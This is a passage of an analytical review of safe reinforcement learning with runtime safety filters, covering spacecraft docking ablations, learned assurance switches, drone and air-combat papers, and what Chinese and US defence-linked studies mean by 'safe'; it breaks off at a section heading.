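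The experiments used two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns only from experience gathered with its current policy, while SAC also learns from older experience and adds a reward for trying unfamiliar actions.

The docking experiments used four filters, one for each combination of two design choices. Each filter was either a Simplex switch or a barrier filter, and it judged safety either by a formula worked out in advance ("explicit" in the paper's terms) or by simulating the backup controller from the next state ("implicit"). The pendulum experiments used only an implicit Simplex filter.

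Finally, the researchers varied what the learning algorithm found out about its mistakes:

- With no filter and no penalty, it trained on the task reward alone.
- With no filter but a penalty, it lost points whenever the spacecraft broke the speed limit.
- With a filter and no penalty, the filter corrected unsafe actions, but the training records showed the action that the policy had proposed.
- With a filter and a penalty, it also lost points each time the filter intervened.
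- With corrected actions, the records showed the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it.

The researchers trained each of 88 combinations ten times from different random starting numbers, because one lucky run can make a poor method look good. They then tested every trained policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

### What happened without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if it does much worse without the filter. The clearest case was the pendulum policies trained with PPO and corrected actions. With the filter on, they kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, and the filter intervened about 28 times per run. With the filter off, the pendulum fell out of bounds after 65 steps on average.

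The docking results are more complicated. These are the averages for PPO in two dimensions, with the implicit Simplex filter:

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No filter, penalty | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Filter, penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
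| Filter, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 of 133 |

Policies trained with the safety filter but without a penalty docked in 92% of flights with the filter on and 34% with it removed. Testing them only with the filter on would not have revealed this drop.

The drop alone does not prove that training with the filter made the policies behave badly. Policies trained without a filter also did far better with one, docking in 73% of flights instead of 27%, because this filter helps any policy that flies poorly. Comparing the two groups with the filter off is a fairer test of the training. The filter-trained policies then docked slightly more often than the others (34% against 27%), but they were speeding for 84% of their steps instead of 45%. The filter had hidden this unsafe behavior while it was on.

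The penalty made the biggest difference. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 93% of flights and almost never exceeded the speed limit. Hamilton and colleagues found this method consistently among the best they tested. They recommend combining a filter with a penalty when the training itself has to be safe, as on a real robot.

A penalty did not always prevent dependence on the filter, as the fourth row shows. The type of filter also mattered. With the explicit Simplex filter and a penalty, policies docked in 88% of two-dimensional flights with the filter on and 89% with it off. In three dimensions, they docked in 94% and 93%. With the two barrier filters and a penalty, the two-dimensional docking rate fell from about 94% to 78% when the filter was turned off, and the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit for about 150 steps per flight. Hamilton and colleagues' explanation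 is that a Simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the policy explores more and learns from more varied experience, whereas a barrier filter steers it away from the safety limits early. Chance also played a part, since policies trained in the same way with different random seeds differed in whether they became dependent.

The size of the penalty may explain some of this. Without a filter, each step over the speed limit lost at least 0.1 points. The penalty for an intervention by the filter was only 0.001, and the reward for docking was 1. The policies in the fourth row needed the filter for 108 steps in an average flight, for a total penalty of about 0.1 points, so the reward gave little incentive to stop using it. The researchers left the effect of the penalty's size for later work, and until someone tests it, the comparison between penalties with and without a filter is not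 quite fair.

A policy can also depend on the filter to fly safely even if it docks about as often without it. Policies trained with the explicit Simplex filter and no penalty docked in 85% of two-dimensional flights with the filter and 83% without it, but without it they exceeded the speed limit for 155 of 230 steps.

Even with that filter on, their average score was −22.5. The other terms in the scoring rules could not have taken a flight much below −3, so most of the loss must have come from the penalty for speeding. About 240 steps slightly over the speed limit would produce a penalty of that size, and the filter intervened on 242 steps. The spacecraft was probably drifting just past the limit before the filter corrected it. The tables count violations only with the filter off, so they cannot confirm this.

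In the three-dimensional docking task, policies trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 80% of flights. With the implicit barrier filter on, the same policies docked in 3% of flights because the filter overrode them at every step.

The findings on learning speed are less certain. PPO needed less experience when it trained with a filter, especially when a penalty was added. Agents docked successfully earlier in training with barrier filters but reached high scores sooner with Simplex filters. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO gains more from a filter than SAC does. However, SAC hardly learned to dock, succeeding in under 6% of flights in every two-dimensional test, and the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. The difference may be due more to those values than to the algorithms.

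The Department of Defense supported the study through a graduate fellowship programme. The rest of the funding came from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Innovation Pipeline Fund and a research centre administered by Wright State University.

### When a filter should intervene

A safety filter has to intervene early enough to prevent accidents, but not so early that it cuts missions short unnecessarily. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) examines this tradeoff for a small six-rotor drone that has to follow a route inside a box of permitted airspace. The drone's only backup is to stop its rotors and open a parachute, which ends the mission. In the simulated winds, the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights if nothing intervened.

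The researchers used RL to train a metacontroller, the switch that opens the parachute. It loses 1 point if the drone leaves the box and a smaller amount, α, if it opens the parachute. If α is 0.2 and the parachute always keeps the drone inside, then, ignoring discounting, the switch should open the parachute whenever the drone would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of leaving the box. With a larger α, the switch should open the parachute less often, so the drone completes more missions but also leaves the box more often.

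Training the switch was awkward because RL learns by trying actions at random. If the switch opened the parachute at random on 1% of steps, a 500-step flight would end with the parachute open more than 99% of the time, and training would include almost no completed missions. The researchers therefore started training on flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge.

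Lazarus and colleagues then compared the learned switch with the simple rule at many settings of both. They plotted how often each switch opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside the box. The learned switch did better throughout. It could use speed and wind to distinguish a drone flying along the edge from one heading across it. The score did not depend on where the parachute came down. The paper names no funder and describes civilian uses for the drone.

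Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, studied backup controllers that can return control to the untrusted controller. Two of the seven authors worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, though the paper names no funder. The paper first describes a fault in a popular kind of switch, which leaves the untrusted controller in charge until it detects a collision a short way ahead. By then, it may be too late for the backup to save the vehicle. Switching while the backup can still prevent a collision is safe but can be too cautious, because the untrusted controller might have avoided the collision without help.

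Their alternative is to learn when to switch. The switch earns 1 point for each step it leaves the untrusted controller in charge and pays a large penalty for any collision. The penalty is

rₘₐₓ / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where rₘₐₓ is the highest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. In the proof n is the number of possible states, and in the experiments it is the longest permitted run. With γ = 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points. No run can earn more than 200. Even at the 400th step, when discounting has shrunk the penalty to 200, a collision cancels everything the switch could have earned. Miller and colleagues prove that if any safe way of switching exists, the highest-scoring one is safe.

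The experiments tested the method on simulated vehicles that follow a leader without hitting it. They compared it with a switch based on reachability, a calculation of every position the vehicle could reach within a set time. The table gives the share of time that each switch left the untrusted controller in charge, averaged over 100 runs with varied conditions.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability switch |
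|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a straight road | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a leader around a curve | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings and terrain | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither switch allowed a violation in these runs. A hundred runs without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a separate set of tests from fixed starting positions, the reachability switch allowed a violation in one of three cruise-control cases, and the learned switch allowed none. But some of the learned switch's margins were small. In one curved-path case it came within 86 milliseconds of a collision, compared with 153 milliseconds for the reachability switch.

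The proof covers only the best possible switch, which training may not find. In two scenarios, the reachability switch left the untrusted controller in charge for longer without a violation, so the learned switch was not the best possible there, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. In those scenarios, the evidence that the learned switch is safe comes only from the tests.

The share of time the untrusted controller is in charge is also a doubtful measure of performance. When the researchers rewarded the cruise-control switch for keeping the car near its assigned position, the switch used that controller only 5.6% of the time, but the car followed the leader slightly more closely than before.

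Lazarus and colleagues ruled out neural networks for the switch because they are hard to verify, and used a weighted sum of nine quantities, such as wind speed and distance to the edge. Miller and colleagues used networks with between 500,000 and 2.1 million parameters. These were much faster than the reachability calculation, taking about 4 milliseconds per decision instead of roughly 190 in the aircraft scenario. But a filter's main advantage is that engineers can check it, and a network this large loses much of that advantage.

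### Failures between the pilot, the filter and the policy

All these experiments treat the filter and the policy as a closed system, but on a real aircraft they share control with a crew and other safety devices. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how this combination could fail in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by RL flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader.

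The aircraft has three safeguards. A barrier filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the test range. An envelope monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and roll rate, and hands control to a human if they go outside set bounds. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

The analysts listed the losses they wanted to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then drew a diagram of every signal between the people and the machines. For each signal they asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early, late, or too long or short. The dangers they found include these:

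- The filter orders a manoeuvre outside the envelope monitor's bounds. The monitor then disconnects the filter and gives the aircraft to the pilot.
- An engineer turns the filter off and on again while the aircraft is already too close to the leader, and the filter cannot find a safe command.
- The monitor reports the wrong status, so the pilot does not know that nobody is flying the aircraft.
- The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots.
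- The policy stays within every limit, but its manoeuvres strain the pilot so much that he or she cannot react.

A count of the policy's violations would miss most of these. In the last case, the count would be zero.

The analysis also found rules that the filter would not enforce. The aircraft should stay out of the leader's jet wash, for instance, and remain low enough for the pilot to see the leader. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft safety constraints, because breaking them briefly may be harmless. Training would encourage the policy to follow them, and the pilot would watch for lapses. One resulting requirement is to tell the pilot that the filter does not protect against these lapses.

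Like Hobbs's survey of safety filters, the analysis counts mission failure as a loss. It therefore treats a lost data recording as a hazard, and a pilot taking over too early as an "unsafe control action", because the test then ends without producing its results.

The method finds possible failures but does not estimate how likely they are, and the authors describe their requirements as early work. The planned test would still have examined the ablation study's question in flight, using one network trained with a filter and another trained without one. Support for the analysis came from two directorates of the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the laboratory's contracts, the Test Resource Management Center, and a University of Cincinnati programme for women in science and engineering.

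### More spacecraft, and drones standing in for satellites

Later experiments at the laboratory moved from docking to inspection, in which one or more spacecraft circle another and examine its surface. Many were part of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), the programme that also funded McQuinn and colleagues' study of six simultaneous limits. One STARS-funded study, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), trained a single inspector with and without a safety filter.

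Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, trained several inspector spacecraft together with a safety filter. The target had 100 points on its surface, and an inspector could record a point only if it was in view and in sunlight. Normally, adding a spacecraft means retraining the network, because each spacecraft adds numbers to the network's input. The researchers replaced those numbers with a fixed set of distance readings, like those from a laser scanner. Different versions of this input helped the group complete the task more efficiently than inspectors with no information about each other.

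The filter relies on more assumptions when there are more spacecraft. Dunlap and colleagues assume that it knows the exact position and speed of every other inspector, which is better information than the policies had. Their rule against collisions between inspectors also assumes that both will brake. Each inspector has a mass of 12 kg and 1 newton of thrust, so it can brake at about 0.083 m/s². This rule alone would allow two inspectors 30 metres apart to approach each other at 3.16 m/s. If one lost its thrusters, the other would need 60 metres to stop the approach, and they would collide at 2.2 m/s. The study's other limits would normally keep them slower than this.

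Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) summarise the three-year programme in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*. They report that policies come to depend on a filter unless the reward discourages it, for example by penalising interventions. In the 2022 results, however, some policies became dependent despite the penalty, and others trained without a penalty did not.

In one STARS experiment, three inspectors learned to fly between fixed points around a target. When two points were less than 250 metres apart and the inspectors' paths were likely to cross, a collision was practically certain, which is a good reason to keep a filter. Another project tried to do without one. Its team and researchers at Stanford proved that a particular network would always dock without crashing from anywhere in a bounded region. The method works only for small networks with simple motion, in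 this case docking in two dimensions.

The programme also built a laboratory in which small drones imitate satellites. A computer calculates how a satellite would move in orbit, and the drone follows that path at a reduced scale. Engineers can then test how the policy, the filter and the operator's screen work together on moving machines. The orbital motion still comes from equations, so an error in them would carry over to the drones. Separate tests measured how fast the software ran on processors built for spacecraft.

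### Who chooses the limits

These experiments are well suited to comparing training methods. The ablation study used the same physics and tests for every policy, so a large difference in docking rates probably came from the training. The simulator gave the policies complete and accurate information, and Hamilton and colleagues left sensor noise and real robots to future work.

Simulated flights could not have shown, however many were run, whether the speed limit was right. The limit was 0.41 m/s at 100 metres. If a real docking required a limit of 0.3 m/s at that distance, a policy that flew at 0.4 m/s would still have had a perfect safety record in simulation.

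STARS drew its limits from a hazard analysis, and its summary lists rules against collisions, excessive speed, pointing sensors at the Sun and running out of power. Hobbs and colleagues note that the intent of these rules mostly stayed the same during the programme, but their formal meaning varied with the filter and the task. On the prototype control screen, an operator can change a limit's value, rank the limits by priority or turn some off. The team had not yet tested how well operators would use these controls.

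## Published papers: what Chinese, US and other defence-linked studies count as safe

Researchers who train a policy have to specify what it is rewarded and penalised for, so their equations show what they mean by "safe", whatever the paper's title suggests. But a close reading of a few papers cannot show how common each meaning is, and the available counts of military AI research don't measure this.

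### Papers by China's security forces

Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, counted AI papers from 2010 to 2019 whose authors listed an affiliation with the Chinese military, the paramilitary People's Armed Police or the Ministry of Public Security. They found 51,602 papers that appeared only in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of Chinese-language publications. Another 3,734 appeared elsewhere, mostly in English, so a search that missed the CNKI-only papers would find about one in fifteen of the total.

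The security forces' output of AI papers grew by about 18% a year from 2017 to 2019, while their output on all subjects fell by about 3% a year. The military wrote 94% of these AI papers in CNKI. About 12% of the papers had authors at hospitals or other medical organisations, so not all of this work concerns weapons.

Of the papers, 13,093 were in research areas with a strong AI focus, and Murdick and colleagues sorted these by application. Computer vision accounted for 5,503, robotics for 546 and language processing for 383. The other 6,661 went into a general group that includes path planning, targeting and the detection of network intrusions. Neither RL nor safety has a separate group, so the counts cannot show how much of this research concerns safe RL.

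The count also relies on where authors work. It leaves out research that the armed forces paid civilians to do, and most researchers at the Seven Sons are civilians. CSET later extended the count to 2020 and added universities. The Seven Sons published more AI papers than any other group it examined, including the 37 universities run by the armed forces. From 2018 they published slightly more of these papers outside CNKI than in it (3,802 against 3,781 in 2018), while the military's own universities still published mainly in Chinese. An English-language search for Chinese military research will therefore find papers from the Seven Sons much more easily than papers from the military's own universities.

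### Military contracts for AI

Contracts are better evidence than papers of what a military wants to buy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's output by hand. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract.

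The Seven Sons won 114 of the contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 and Harbin Engineering University won 10, including one for a "mission reconstruction model" for swarms of underwater drones. These figures cover only public notices, and some from early 2023 are missing. They also do not show who paid for any particular paper.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined an earlier stage of buying, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from the same two years. One was for a command system that would "support typical deep reinforcement learning algorithms", and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to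 later work. They also chose not to count requests by technique, because many involved several techniques and others gave too little detail.

### China's share of safety research

The Map of Science, a public tool run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), groups research papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. Cluster 18683 covers safe RL. The only figure found for China's share of that cluster comes from a reader's comment below Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The commenter filtered the map for AI safety clusters in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese and found eight, including this one. The comment gives no exact share, and it is weak evidence even that the share exceeds 10%.

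The map also undercounts Chinese work. ETO's *Documentation* says the map leaves out papers available only in China-based journals. If a cluster showed 1,000 papers, 120 of them Chinese, and left out another 200 from those journals, China's true share would be 27% instead of 12%.

Counts of AI safety research as a whole have a similar gap. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022. American authors contributed to 40% of them and Chinese authors to 12%. Among the most cited tenth, the shares were 58% and 20%. The count left out articles without an English title or abstract. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, again put China second, but found Chinese authors less common in safety research than in AI research generally.

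In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used data that included CNKI to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They found eight clusters with 15,197 papers. One of their search terms was "safe exploration", the problem of learning by trial and error without dangerous trials, but none of the eight clusters was mainly about safe RL. They also searched with Chinese keywords and found no further clusters. They suggest that Chinese work on these subjects either appears in English or cites enough English-language research to fall into the same clusters.

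None of these counts measures how much safe-RL research armed forces pay for. Murdick and colleagues counted employers, McFaul and colleagues counted contracts, and ETO counted authors' countries. To measure military funding, someone would have to collect the acknowledgements of safe-RL papers in both languages and decide how to count papers with mixed funding. The shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, which had both military and civilian funders, could count as one military-funded paper or as a fraction of one.

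### A drone that is safe when nobody detects it

In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, Fu and Yang (2026) train a simulated drone to reach a target area guarded by enemy drones. Both authors work at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the paper names no funder. The drone is unarmed and on a reconnaissance mission, but the enemy drones can attack it.

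The reward has four parts:

- The drone earns points for getting closer to the target, and a large bonus for arriving.
- It loses points whenever it is within an enemy's detection range.
- It loses points for leaving the mission area.
- It loses points if it stays under attack for longer than a set time.

Fu and Yang introduce the second part with the words "To ensure flight safety". They use "flight safety" to mean staying undetected, whereas in civil aviation it mostly means avoiding crashes. No part of the reward concerns collisions, although the paper's highlights include "proactive collision avoidance". The drone flies at a fixed height over a flat map with only the two sides on it, so it cannot hit the ground or a bystander.

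The other uses of "safe" in the paper also refer to the enemy. "Safe cruise" is the part of the flight before the drone has found any enemies. The "safety threshold" is the longest time it may spend under attack. Whether a flight is safe also depends on the enemy's sensors. In the simulation an enemy can detect the drone from 1.5 km away, so a drone 1.6 km away is safe. If the enemy fitted a sensor with a range of 1.7 km, the same flight would be unsafe.

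The rule against detection is only a penalty, so a large enough saving in time could outweigh it. The reward for approaching the target adds up to the same total for a direct flight as for a detour, because a drone that moves away from the target loses reward that it regains on the way back. But the discount factor is 0.99, so a bonus that arrives 68 steps later is worth only about half as much. Fu and Yang give no values for the bonus or the penalties, so a reader cannot work out how much exposure the policy would allow to arrive sooner.

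The drone's controller contains three neural networks, one for cruising, one for avoiding detection and one for escaping an attack. Each network estimates how much better each possible action is than the average action, and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate from any of them. Fu and Yang trained the cruising network with a reward that ignores enemy threats. Under the selection rule, this network could still determine the drone's action inside an enemy's detection range if it produced the highest estimate. The size of its estimates depends partly on how large its rewards were in training.

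The results compare this method with four others:

| Method | Reached the target | Average number of exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Yang's full method | 88% | 0.24 |
| The same without predicting enemy movements | 80% | 1.15 |
| Game theory | 77% | 1.41 |
| Particle swarm optimisation, a search method | 69% | 1.87 |
| Ordinary RL | 64% | 1.56 |

The drop in exposures is large, but the smaller differences need caution. Fu and Yang report 50 runs of each method, but their success rates of 69% and 77% would require 34.5 and 38.5 successes, which is impossible. They also describe exposure as a count in one place and a time in seconds in another. If 44 of 50 flights succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Fu and Yang do not separate drones that the enemy shot down from drones that failed in some other way, so their results do not measure survival directly.

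### A pursuer that is safe when it keeps its target in range

*TRUST-UP* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies drones that follow other drones. Its main authors are at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The country's National Research Foundation and Civil Aviation Authority paid for the research, and the paper describes civilian uses such as emergency response and traffic monitoring. It is therefore a comparison from outside defence, on a task that armed forces also care about.

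Its safety filter uses control barrier functions to enforce three limits:

- The pursuer must stay at least 0.5 units away from every other drone and obstacle.
- It must stay within 1 unit of its target, so that its sensors can still detect it. Deng and colleagues call this "sensing safety".
- Its control input, which stands for thrust, must stay below a maximum that changes with the situation.

The first limit is about safety in the ordinary sense, while the second protects the mission. A pursuer that loses its target has failed at its task but has not hurt anyone, and people under its path might prefer that it stop the pursuit. In training, the policy also earns points for staying between 0.5 and 1 unit from its target, so "safe" and "successful" mean the same thing for the second limit.

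The third limit, on maximum thrust, can change during a simulation. About 125 seconds into one run, the targets turned sharply and the filter raised the maximum so that the pursuers could keep them in range. It therefore relaxed one safety limit to satisfy another that served the mission. On a real drone, the filter could not raise the maximum thrust beyond what the motors can produce.

Deng and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the filter can always find a command that satisfies the limits. The proof considers three cases, and in each case only one kind of limit restricts the drone. The hard cases are those in which two limits restrict it at once. Suppose a target flies into a gap 0.8 units wide. The drone cannot follow without coming within 0.5 units of one side or the other, and once the target is far enough into the gap, the drone must break a limit or lose the target.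 McQuinn and colleagues' satellite had the same problem with its antenna, so they chose in advance which limit it could break.

In two simulated scenarios, the pursuers kept within their limits with the filter on. Without it, one pursuer hit an obstacle in the first scenario, and the two came within 0.28 units of each other in the second. With the filter, they were 0.52 units apart at the same moment. This comparison favours the filter, because the policy had trained without obstacles or disturbances. An ordinary policy trained among obstacles might have done better. The filter also had shared and synchronised information about the position of every drone.

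Deng and colleagues devote much of their paper to people. They argue that a drone can avoid a pedestrian and still frighten them, so drones should keep a wider "trust radius" around people than around objects. Theirs is the only one of these papers that tries to put bystanders' comfort into an equation. However, the simulations contain four drones, two round obstacles and no people, and they use the same 0.5-unit distance for everything. The results show that the filter can keep a distance, but provide no evidence that this distance would make anyone feel safe.

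### A dogfight where success means a kill

In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated combat aircraft to shoot down another. They work at Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, both among the Seven Sons, but these affiliations are not evidence of who paid for the work.

The aircraft learns partly from expert examples and partly by trial and error. It succeeds if it catches its opponent, locks on and destroys it with its single missile. The opponent flies in one of three set patterns: straight ahead, weaving or circling. Li and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%.

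Li and colleagues' definition of success does not require the aircraft to return, to keep a distance from other traffic or to check what it is shooting at. It does include distance to the other aircraft, but as a condition for locking on. The three papers use distance differently. Fu and Yang's drone is safe when it is far from the enemy, Deng and colleagues' drone is safe when it is neither too near nor too far, and Li and colleagues' aircraft has to be at the right distance to attack.

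### Seven definitions compared

The table adds four studies with American military links, all described earlier. All seven studies took their results from simulations or, in one case, a video game. They were chosen because their definitions differ and are not a representative sample of the field. Only one is from 2026. None is an American study of air combat, and neither Chinese paper has a confirmed military funder.

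| Study | Institution or funder | What "safe" or "successful" stands for | Whose harm counts | Penalty or hard limit | Guarantee or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Yang | Northwestern Polytechnical University; no funder named | "Flight safety": staying out of enemy detection range | The drone's and its own side's | Penalty | 88% reached the target |
| Li and colleagues | Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University | "Success": shooting down the opponent | No harm is part of the definition | No safety limit in the task | Up to 100% success |
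| Deng and colleagues | Singapore's research foundation and civil aviation authority | "Collision safety" and "sensing safety": avoiding objects and keeping the target in range | The drone's, anyone's it might hit, and the user's | Hard limits | Proof that treats each limit alone; two scenarios |
| Hamilton and colleagues | US Department of Defense and Air Force Research Laboratory, among others | Keeping below a speed limit near another spacecraft | Both spacecraft's | Both, in different versions | 880 policies, each tested with and without the filter |
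| McQuinn and colleagues | US Department of Defense | Keeping six limits on pointing, heat, power and rotation | The satellite's | Hard limits, one of which can give way | 98.32% of 5,000 runs |
| Miller and colleagues | Two of seven authors at the Air Force Research Laboratory; no funder named | Following a leader without a collision | Both vehicles' | Large penalty on the switch | Proof for the best possible switch only |
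| Alshiekh and colleagues (submarine game) | Three US military organisations and several civilian funders | Surfacing before oxygen runs out, and not surfacing needlessly | The player's submarine | Hard limit | Proof, if the model is right |

### Is "safe" a polite word for mission success?

A cynical reading is that defence researchers say "safe" because it sounds better than "effective". The test is whether a policy could have either quality without the other. If it could, "safe" means something separate from "effective".

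Fu and Yang use "flight safety" to mean avoiding detection, which is an odd use of the term but is distinct from success. Their drone succeeds by getting within 1 km of the target, even if an enemy has already detected it. A drone that stayed at its starting point, far from any enemy, would be perfectly safe but would never succeed. The results also suggest that safety and success are distinct, although their flaws limit how much they prove. Particle swarm optimisation reached the target more often than ordinary RL (69% against 64%) but was also exposed to the enemy more often.

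"Sensing safety", the limit that fails the test, comes from a civilian paper with civilian funders. Li and colleagues, who study shooting down aircraft, had the most reason to use a euphemism but described their goal as success. These three papers therefore give little support to the cynical reading as a claim about defence research. The standard terminology of barrier functions is a better explanation. Engineers call the region a machine must stay in the "safe set", whatever the reason for staying there, so once they write a sensor's range as a barrier function, losing the target counts as a safety violation.

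Some American researchers also include the mission in safety, but they do so explicitly. Hobbs and colleagues list mission failure as a loss, so readers can see where safety and the mission overlap and can disagree with that choice.

### Is survivability an ordinary engineering limit?

Survivability can also be read more generously, as a design requirement like any other. McQuinn and colleagues' limits keep a satellite's battery charged and prevent overheating. Few people would object to calling these safety limits, because they protect the machine. An enemy missile would do more damage than a flat battery, so it seems arbitrary to count only protection against the flat battery as safety.

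This point has considerable merit. Designers can measure exposure to an enemy just as they measure temperature, and can use either in the same equations. Fu and Yang are also open about what they mean. Their abstract describes a conflict between "mission efficiency" and what it accurately calls "survivability", and their reward clearly penalises being detected.

But survivability differs from a temperature limit in three ways that affect what a safety claim is worth.

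First, an enemy adapts to safety measures, whereas a battery does not. The enemy drones in Fu and Yang's simulation follow a fixed rule and fly at 15 m/s, while the drone they are trying to catch flies at 25 m/s. Faster or better-coordinated enemies could make the drone much less likely to survive under the same policy. A shield can allow for any behaviour within a model of the opponent, but its guarantee then depends on how good the designer's information about the enemy is.

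Second, unlike keeping a satellite cool, flying a drone undetected across a defended border makes the people on the other side less secure, and they would not describe the flight as safe.

Third, measures that protect a drone from an enemy can endanger people on neither side. A drone that turns off its lights and transponder is harder for an enemy to find, but also harder for an airliner to avoid. Turning them off would still improve a safety score based only on detection.

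The generous reading therefore holds when researchers write "survivability" but not when they write "flight safety", because readers from civil aviation will assume that someone checked for collisions. By the rule of thumb that Zhao quotes, detection by an enemy is a matter of security. Anquan covers both safety and security, so "flight safety" might be a translation of a phrase that sounds natural in Chinese. This is only a guess, since Fu and Yang wrote in English and do not discuss the point.

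### Do the countries differ?

The table shows a difference in tasks rather than a national one. The two Chinese papers are about getting past an enemy and shooting one down. Of the four studies with American military links, two are mainly about spacecraft, one is about following a leader, and only the submarine game has opponents. A docking study has no enemy to avoid in any country, and the choice of examples determined which tasks appear for each country.

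Two pairs of studies allow a fairer comparison because the tasks within each pair are nearly the same. In one pair, Deng and colleagues in Singapore and Miller and colleagues in the United States both studied vehicles that follow another vehicle, and both counted a collision as a safety violation. Deng and colleagues also counted losing the leader as unsafe, while Miller and colleagues treated staying in position as a matter of performance and tested it separately. Deng's civilian team therefore included more of the mission in its definition of safety than Miller's team, which included military scientists.

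The studies in the second pair are less closely matched. The submarine game in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper and the air-combat simulation in Fu and Yang's both place a vehicle among opponents. In both, the safety rules protect the researchers' own vehicle but don't limit what happens to anyone else. Alshiekh and colleagues' American-funded study enforced its rules with a shield and Fu and Yang's Chinese study used a penalty, but the studies had different aims. Alshiekh and colleagues were presenting a method of enforcing rules, whereas Fu and Yang were trying to improve the success rate.

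The two Chinese papers also differ from each other. One has a term for the drone's survival and calls it safety, while the other defines its goal without one. The variation within one country is as great as the variation between countries, so these examples give no reason to think that Chinese and American engineers mean different things by "safe" when they work on the same problem, though they don't show that the meanings are the same either.

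A few papers would be too small a sample to establish how common rules to protect bystanders are, or whether countries differ, even if they had been picked at random. If two randomly chosen Chinese papers both lacked such a rule, the share of all such Chinese papers that have one could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. If ten lacked one, the share could still be as high as 26%. If 30% of one country's papers and 50% of another's had such a rule, it would take about 93 papers from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

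An English-language sample would miss most of what Chinese military authors publish, and no sample of open papers would include classified work from China or the US. A researcher comparing the two countries would need to pick one task, such as drone pursuit, collect papers on it from both the Chinese database CNKI and English-language databases, and have people classify each cost function without knowing which country it came from.

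## Tests on real aircraft and vehicles

Unlike a simulated aircraft, which responds exactly as its equations require, a real one is affected by late sensor readings, imperfect actuators and wind. Because of these problems, and because a mistake may kill somebody, test teams let a learned policy fly only with other safeguards in place. The safeguards make the results harder to interpret, because a safe flight may be due to the policy, the safeguards or the crew.

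### Assurance for machines that learn

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to produce evidence that machines with learned parts are safe. Engineers traditionally follow strict design standards and then test the finished machine against its requirements. According to the programme's official description, *Assured Autonomy*, that approach assumes that the machine stops learning once it is in use.

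The programme proposed "continual assurance" instead. At the design stage, engineers make a provisional argument that the system is safe and functions correctly. They then monitor the system in operation and update the argument as the system and its surroundings change. The programme covered any "learning-enabled component", meaning a part whose behaviour is learned, such as an image classifier, a controller trained by RL or a learned model of how a vehicle moves.

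Continual assurance therefore covers two senses of "safe", avoiding harm and meeting the specification. A DARPA programme briefing defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". This definition states the declaration's purpose but sets no standard for the evidence behind it.

An early demonstration used a Boeing system for taxiing an aircraft. According to the programme's website, Assured Autonomy, the team simulated a defect in the learned component, and a run-time monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built monitors that detect unusual inputs. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists airport images, a self-driving simulator and an underwater vehicle among the test cases.

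### A collision-avoidance network on a Cessna

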